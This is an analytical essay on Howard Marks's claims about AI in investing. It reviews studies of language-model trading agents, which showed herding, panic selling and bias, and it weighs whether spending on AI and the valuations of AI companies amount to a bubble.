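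A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve on the market's forecasts when the two are averaged, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them chances of 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.13, and the AI gave them 50% and 80%, for a slightly worse score of 0.145. Averaging the forecasts gives 70% and 65%, for a score of about 0.106, which is better than either.

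This is the most encouraging evidence about AI's judgment for Marks's purposes. It literally supports "better than most people", because most people are not superforecasters. But an investor has to beat the market price, which already reflects the opinions of the best-informed people who cared to bet. Most forecasting questions also have precedents; central banks, for example, have cut rates many times. Results on such questions are therefore little evidence of how AI would do in situations like the autumn of 2008, where Marks expects people to keep an advantage.

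### Fear, greed and bias

Marks wrote that AI shouldn't feel fear or greed and was hopefully less prone to bias. But in 2020 Wang's models behaved much like frightened investors. On average, shares made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February 2020 and 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June prices had regained most of their losses, but the models still held only 42% in shares. Marks has warned clients against this mistake for decades, and Oaktree made a lot of money by avoiding it in 2008.

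A model doesn't need emotions to make this mistake, and the money lost is the same without them. Wang's prompts labelled the state of the market and reported its volatility, and advice to hold fewer shares when prices swing wildly is common in the text that models are trained on. Models may also have learned from text written by people who panicked.

The agents that Li and colleagues tested erred in the opposite direction. They were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when markets fell, so they lost heavily in bad years. AI models apparently don't share a single approach to risk. In Hong Kong, Gemini and DeepSeek borrowed heavily while GPT-5.4 kept its bets small.

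Language models also show some human biases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe a study in which models forecasting share returns overestimated how much recent performance would continue, as people do. However, the models were better than people at judging how uncertain their forecasts were, which is an advantage if, as Marks thinks, false certainty gets investors into trouble.

Marks had allowed for the possibility that AI would pick up bias from its training material, and Zhu and colleagues observed such bias in a model from the Chinese developer StepFun. When they gave it company names without prices, it traded on reputation alone and lost a little money. It kept its cash when they replaced the names with aliases. Given both real names and prices, it called the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and bought it.

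A model's habits are easier to correct than a person's, though. Wang added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to hold 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or worrying. GPT-5.6 Luna's share of money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. Few fund managers could reliably follow such a rule in a boom. The rule still has to be a good one, and the opposite rule would have been better in March 2020.

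### Many models trading alike

If thousands of AI agents sell at the bottom of the market together, they can push prices even lower, whereas one investor who sells then harms only their own clients.

Wang found that all five models that traded regularly, which came from three developers, preferred the shares with the most positive news. This preference didn't pay, because good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns (the rank correlation was 0.004, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The ten models in the Chinese test also all preferred volatile shares whose prices had just moved, while most of the conventional machine-learning programs there preferred less volatile ones. Models from rival companies probably resemble each other because they are trained on much of the same text.

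Wang's agents went from 69% in shares at the market's peak in 2020 to 14% at the low, while share prices fell by a third. Funds with $100 billion that did the same would have had to sell between $35 billion and $50 billion of shares in 23 trading days, depending on how early they started selling. Other investors would have had to buy those shares during the crash.

This is only a warning, because the simulated trades moved no prices and the agents were less alike than their average suggests. One of Wang's runs kept an average of 2% of its money in shares, and another kept 98%. In Alpha Arena, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices and Claude rarely did. People also sell together in a panic, so AI would make crashes worse only if its users behaved more alike than the investors they replaced. A popular model with a standard prompt could have that effect. Marks had wondered about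 this kind of uniformity in 2018, but his February memo doesn't mention the danger.

### Replacing professionals without beating the market

The tests give good support to Marks's claim that AI can process financial data better than most professionals, and some support to the idea that it can match good human forecasters. They don't support the hope that AI is free of the behaviour that fear and bias cause. No one has yet shown that a general-purpose language model can choose shares well enough to beat the market for long.

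Marks's prediction about jobs could come true even if AI models don't beat the market. Most professionals don't beat it either, so an AI could replace many of them by matching their results for less money. A manager who charges 0.6% a year on $1 billion costs clients $6 million a year, far more than running a model once a week. But clients who only want to avoid that fee can already buy an index fund, which has a better record than either the managers or the models. Index funds have threatened those managers for decades, and AI adds little to that threat.

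Wang concluded that people who build trading agents should supply the investment idea themselves and use the model to carry it out, because the models followed instructions well but found no edge of their own. An investor who has an edge could then use a model in place of a team, which makes AI a newer threat to the analysts who work for such investors.

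## The value of the technology and the price of AI assets

An investor who buys an S&P 500 fund instead of choosing shares still makes a large bet on AI. In December 2025 Marks quoted a Fortune headline that credited AI with 75% of the index's gains. By October 2026 Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone made up about 21% of the index, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In 1999 it took nearly ten companies to reach that share. Most people with a pension therefore have some interest in whether AI companies' shares are worth their price, and a high opinion of the technology isn't enough to judge that.

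### Good technologies that lost money

In the December memo, Marks drew on a Wired article about two technologies of the 1920s. When the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) began broadcasting in 1919, people could see that radio was powerful but not how it would make money. It might have become a way for department stores to attract customers, a public service for Sunday sermons, or entertainment paid for by advertisers. Investors bought shares anyway, and RCA lost 97% of its value in the crash that began in 1929. Charles Lindbergh demonstrated the potential of aviation in 1927 by flying alone from New York to Paris. Aviation shares fell by 96% from May 1929 to May 1932.

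Radio and air travel both changed the world, but someone who bought RCA shares at their peak could have been right about radio and still waited decades to break even. A share that has fallen 97% must rise 33-fold to regain its old price, which takes about 37 years at 10% a year.

These two cases exaggerate the danger of new technology, because almost everything fell in those years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 89%, which left its investors with $11 of every $100, compared with $3 for RCA's. RCA still did much worse than ordinary large companies, but the Depression caused much of the loss. Marks pointed out that the Depression had many causes besides these two bubbles.

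His other examples don't depend on 1929. The memo opens with the journalist Derek Thompson's comparison of AI with the American railway boom of the 1860s. Thompson wrote that railways, electricity and broadband were all bubbles and all transformed the country. Warren Buffett made a similar point about the car industry, where about 2,000 American companies had shrunk to three.

Marks took a distinction between two kinds of bubble from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. A *mean-reversion bubble* forms around a financial fad, such as subprime mortgages, and leaves the world much as it was. An *inflection bubble* forms around a technology that changes the world permanently, as railways and the internet did. Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles can do good, because excited investors pay for many experiments at once and for infrastructure that patient investors would have taken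 decades to build.

Marks agreed, but added that inflection bubbles destroy wealth too. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and its owners expect to earn $100 million a year, a return of 10%. Competitors then build too many data centres, the income falls by half and the owners go bankrupt. A buyer who then pays $300 million for it earns 17% a year. Society keeps the computing power, most of which the first owners paid for.

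AI fits this pattern less well than railways do. Tracks and optical fibre stayed useful for decades after their first investors lost money, whereas AI chips may be out of date within a few years. A bust would leave behind buildings and power connections, but perhaps not much useful equipment.

Marks wrote in December that if the enthusiasm for AI didn't produce a bubble, it would be a first, and he was still making this argument in June, according to 华尔街见闻. He may be right, but his examples can't prove it. People remember the technologies whose shares crashed, so a list of famous bubbles leaves out any technologies that spread without a bubble.

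### The five questions

In February Marks replaced the question "Is it a bubble?" with five narrower ones.

| Question | Marks's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the technology a fad or an illusion? | No |
| Is its use a distant dream? | No, companies already use it on a large scale |
| Are the people building the infrastructure behaving unwisely? | Builders wasted a lot of capital in every earlier boom, and probably will again |
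| Will the investment earn an adequate return? | Nobody can know for about ten years |
| Are the valuations irrational? | It depends on the company |

The third and fourth answers are compatible. If companies spend $100 billion on data centres and waste $40 billion of it, the other $60 billion could still earn enough to make up the loss.

For the fifth question, Marks sorted companies into three groups. He thought the *hyperscalers*, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that rent out computing power, might be overpriced or underpriced. But because AI is only one part of their very profitable businesses, he thought their current prices were unlikely to be ruinous. He reserved judgment on OpenAI and Anthropic because they had not yet sold shares to the public. He compared start-ups valued at billions of dollars without a product to lottery tickets.

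Eight months later he told CNBC that AI is certainly not a mirage, but that he didn't know whether companies were spending too much on it or whether investors were paying too much for the shares.

### Whether demand justifies the building

In its tutorial, Claude had argued that AI companies were not overbuilding, because customers wanted more computing power than the companies could supply.

Marks supported this by distinguishing two kinds of capital expenditure, or *capex*. Training capex pays for equipment to develop new models, before anyone knows whether customers will want them. Inference capex pays for equipment to run models that people already use. By February, more money was going into inference than training, and Marks thought rapid growth in revenue was validating the inference spending.

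He then found two gaps in Claude's reasoning. Claude hadn't necessarily allowed for all the data centres that companies had already started or planned, and demand might grow more slowly than the builders expected. Suppose customers want 120 units of computing power, companies can supply 100, and another 60 are under construction. When those are ready, companies can supply 160. If demand has grown by half by then, customers want 180 and the shortage continues. If it has grown by a fifth, they want 144, and 16 units stand idle.

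The same problem weakens Marks's own distinction. A large data centre can take years to plan and build, so a company that builds one for inference is also guessing how many customers will come.

There is a third gap, which Marks didn't mention in February. In December he had reported hearing that services such as ChatGPT and Gemini lost money on every query. A restaurant that charges $10 for meals that cost $30 to make will have a queue outside, but that doesn't justify opening a second restaurant. Demand justifies building only if customers will pay a price that covers the cost.

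A shortage of electricity may prevent the worst glut. Marks told CNBC that companies were talking about expanding their infrastructure to between three and ten times its present size within a few years, and asked where they would get the power. If they can't get it, data centres that already have power will become more valuable, and some companies may own chips they can't switch on.

Marks told Bloomberg Television on 2 November 2026 that plans for $7 trillion of AI spending by 2032 were largely an arms race. On whether the spending could earn an attractive return, he said "who knows" (Mark, 2026, *Oaktree co-chair Howard Marks says Big Tech's $7 trillion AI spending plan*). In an arms race, each company may be right to spend even if together they spend far too much, because a company that stopped while its rivals continued could lose its business.

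As a rough calculation, suppose the companies spent the $7 trillion all at once and wanted to earn 10% a year. The equipment would have to bring in about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs if it lasted ten years, or about $1.8 trillion a year if it lasted five.

Customers were apparently paying much less than that. Someone had told Marks that S&P 500 companies spent only about 0.1% of their revenue on AI computing, which would be $18 billion a year if their combined revenue is around $18 trillion. The figure is hearsay, and it leaves out consumers, governments and other companies. It could reasonably mean that businesses have barely begun to use AI, as an optimist would say, or that the builders are building far ahead of demand, as a pessimist would. Only later spending will show which reading is better.

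### Circular revenue

AI revenue is *circular* when AI companies earn it from each other. Marks recalled a similar practice from the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies had laid too much optical fibre. Two companies might each own a cable but have no sales. If each buys capacity from the other, both can report a profit.

His example in December was Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products, and half the sale price is profit. The chipmaker reports an extra $5 billion of profit. If investors value its shares at 30 times profit and expect such sales to continue, its market value rises by $150 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

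The deal is still sound if people eventually pay the developer enough to cover the cost of the chips. Marks wrote in February that revenue must ultimately come from users who pay for something of real economic value, and that it increasingly did. He considered it an open question how much revenue was circular.

Goldman Sachs expected what critics call circular deals to supply 15% of Nvidia's sales in 2026, according to a New York Times article that Marks quoted. That share is too small to explain most of the growth in Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in November 2026. But hyperscalers are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and their purchases are also bets on future demand. Strong chip sales are therefore good evidence that companies believe in AI, but weaker evidence that AI is earning them money.

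### Shares and loans

Marks knows much more about debt than about technology. His general advice is to own AI companies' shares rather than lend to them. In December he quoted Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, who explained that new technologies usually produce one or a few big winners. A shareholder's gain on the winner can cover the losses on all the others, but a lender to the winner gets only the agreed interest.

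Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten companies. One becomes worth 30 times as much and the rest fail. If the investor bought shares, the $100 million becomes $300 million. If the investor lent the money for a year at 10%, the successful company repays $11 million. If the nine failed companies repay 30% of their loans, the investor gets another $27 million, for a total of $38 million.

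O'Leary added that shares are no better if the eventual winner isn't among the ten. People backed Lycos, an early leader in internet search, and MySpace, an early leader in social media, but both lost to companies that came later.

This advice seems odd from the co-chairman of a firm that mostly lends, and CNBC's Kelly Evans told him so in the interview. Marks replied that Oaktree took part only in special cases, mainly long-term projects such as data centres in places where it is hard to build too many. He distinguished these projects from *neoclouds*, newer companies that rent out AI computing power, because neoclouds are the tenants. This distinction gives Oaktree only limited protection, since the owner of a data centre still needs a tenant who can pay the rent.

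In December, Marks held that lenders can accept an uncertain outcome but not one that is pure conjecture. He doubted whether some 30-year bonds met this standard. Meta and Alphabet had borrowed to invest in AI at interest rates no more than one percentage point above the US government's, and he asked whether that was enough to compensate lenders for 30 years of technological uncertainty.

If a default would cost lenders 60% of their money, an extra percentage point of interest a year covers a default risk of about 1.6% a year, or nearly 40% over the life of the bond. Few people would put the risk for Alphabet that high. But lenders usually want to be paid for more than their average loss, and they can't see everything a company owes. Marks described how companies borrow through *special-purpose vehicles*, separate entities whose debts don't appear in the parent company's accounts. Such vehicles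 contributed greatly to the collapse of Enron.

Smaller borrowers were in more difficulty by the autumn of 2026. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, reported that the neocloud CoreWeave paid 7% interest on 96% of its debt because most of its customers had top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, meant to fund the next wave of data centres, wanted 15–16%. The difference on $1 billion of debt is at least $80 million a year, which can determine whether a data centre makes a profit.

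The bond buyers, who were being asked to pay for CoreWeave's expansion, saw a large risk of not getting their money back. Rike and Buchanan concluded that these buyers no longer believed in the company's business model, but that goes too far, since lenders who had lost all faith wouldn't lend even at 16%.

### Long odds and what they are worth

Marks used a start-up called Etched to show how a huge prize can make almost any price look reasonable. Etched had raised $120 million to build AI chips that would compete with Nvidia's. Suppose success would make it worth $1 trillion and the chance of success is 0.1%. The expected value is then

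0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

which is 8.3 times the $120 million, assuming for simplicity that the money bought the whole company. Marks calls this "lottery-ticket thinking".

He accepts the arithmetic, which leading venture capitalists use with great success, but he objects that the thought of a trillion dollars stops people from judging the probability reasonably. The bet breaks even at 0.012%, or one chance in about 8,300. It is wonderful at 0.1% and loses money at 0.01%, and nobody can distinguish between two start-ups with those chances. Adding up the probabilities is a useful check. If investors value a hundred start-ups as though each had a 5% chance of becoming a trillion-dollar company, they are counting on five such companies.

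The calculation in the November memo is much gloomier, giving a 13% chance of getting four judgments right. For AI, Marks listed six things that an investor has to get at least somewhat right: how the technology develops, the demand for computing power, the structure of competition, who benefits, whether finance is available, and when all this happens. If the chance of getting each one right is 60%, the chance of getting all six right is less than 5% (0.6^6).

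Both figures hold only if the judgments are independent, and for AI they aren't. Strong demand, for example, makes it easier to raise money. If each correct judgment made the next one 80% likely to be correct, the chance of getting all four right would be 31%, and the chance of getting all six right would be 20%.

An investment with a low chance of success can still be a good one if the payoff is large enough. A bet that succeeds 13% of the time is worth making if it pays more than 7.7 times the stake, while one that succeeds 60% of the time loses money on average if it pays only 1.5 times the stake. Etched looked attractive because the possible payoff was so large compared with the price. An AI investor who is probably wrong about something may likewise do well if the shares were cheap enough.

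### What Marks said from June to November

On the podcast Prof G Markets in June, Marks described a scale that runs from analysing ordinary companies to speculating on futuristic ones. He put most popular AI shares closer to the speculative end. According to 24/7 Wall St., he said he would bet that any figure someone named for Anthropic's 2036 profit was wrong by more than half.

He also thought that Anthropic and Nvidia would very probably still be successful in five or ten years. This is consistent with his bet. A successful company might earn $20 billion or $200 billion a year, and an investor who can't say which has no basis for choosing between two very different share prices.

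By October, AI shares had been falling, and Bloomberg reported on the 18th that Marks did not think the market had reached a full bubble. According to Newtalk's summary, he reasoned that investors were still discussing high prices and risky borrowing, whereas in a true bubble they lose sight of risk.

This is a weak test, because people can worry and keep buying. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and technology shares kept rising until March 2000. Marks himself warned about internet stocks two months before that peak.

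On 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by almost 3% at one point and Intel's shares by nearly 30%. Marks told CNBC that such setbacks were healthy, because the worst bubbles form when people think nothing can fail. Three days later Sina reported a similar remark, that the fall had partly dispelled the belief that AI shares never drop. Setbacks may help, but the internet bubble still grew after the Nasdaq fell by about 30% between July and October 1998. The index more than tripled in the next year and a half.

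He also guessed that AI was in about the third inning of a nine-inning game, since companies kept finding demand for the infrastructure they built. He was describing the business cycle, not share prices, which can peak long before an industry does.

In the Bloomberg Television interview on 2 November, Marks said there was no reward for hyperactivity in investing. He doubted whether anyone could estimate the profits of a company like Anthropic five years ahead, which is how value investors usually begin. *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead people who buy after a fall in price. If a share costs $100 and investors expect it to earn $5 in five years, the price is 20 times those earnings. If the price drops to $80 but the expected earnings drop to $3, the share is more expensive relative to those earnings, at 26.7 times.

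On 8 November Marks told the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that it wasn't possible to invest in AI analytically, and that no formula could distinguish a valuable technology from an overpriced investment. He thought optimism had fallen far enough in the preceding weeks for prices to reflect some of the risk.

The November memo appeared three days later. In it, Marks asked who would profit from AI and what it meant for the credit markets, among other questions, but gave no definitive answers. Still, he thought investors couldn't stay out of something so important just because its future was unclear.

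This is uncomfortable for a value investor, who is supposed to buy only what he can value. Marks deals with it through the size and type of the investment. He told CNBC that he preferred relatively safe ways to take part, and the moderate position he had recommended since December limits the damage from being wrong either way.

Marks told CNBC that he expected everyone to have AI models of similar ability eventually. Although he didn't say so, developers would then find it hard to charge high prices, and a company that used AI to cut its costs would have competitors who had done the same. In December he had raised the possibility that price wars would pass the savings on to customers. AI could then make the world much richer without making its investors rich.

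### A bullish and a bearish reading

The two best-known measures of share prices gave opposite impressions in October 2026, according to Newtalk's figures.

| Measure | October 2026 | Internet bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with expected profits, five largest technology companies | 23 times | 65 times |
| Price compared with average profits over ten years, S&P 500 | 41 times | 44 times |

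The two figures differ partly because they cover different companies, but mostly because profits have grown quickly. If a company's profit per share rose by $1 a year from $1 to $10 and is expected to reach $11 next year, a $220 share would cost 20 times expected profit but 40 times the ten-year average of $5.50. The lower figure is the better guide if profit stays at its new level, and the higher one if it doesn't.

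Bulls expect it to last. Wallstreetcn's *Oaktree Capital's Marks* (2025) quotes a column in which Marks said that Nvidia's price of about 30 times expected profits was high but not crazy. In the December memo, he also set out supporters' argument that AI differs from the internet bubble because it already has a billion users, its leading companies are established and profitable, and revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue reportedly grew tenfold in each of the two previous years.

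Bears can reply that AI spending inflates today's profits. When a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips, the chipmaker counts the whole sale at once, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. If it assumes six years, its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. If the chips last only three, the cost should have been $20 billion a year, and the hyperscaler's shares were more expensive relative to its profits than they looked. By June 2026 the hyperscalers had committed more than $600 billion to AI for the year, so the assumed lifespan can substantially change their reported profits.

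Some bears thought the market had already turned. In early November, Mark passed on commentator Tim Knight's opinion that the AI bubble might have just popped. A few weeks of falling prices are poor evidence for that, as the recovery after 1998 shows.

The price of CoreWeave's bonds is better evidence for the bears, but CoreWeave has to borrow to grow. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can pay for much of their building with money from their other businesses, and could survive a bad investment in AI. Their shareholders would lose money on it, but probably far less than 97% of what their shares are worth. CoreWeave's lenders, and investors in start-ups without a product, have much less protection.
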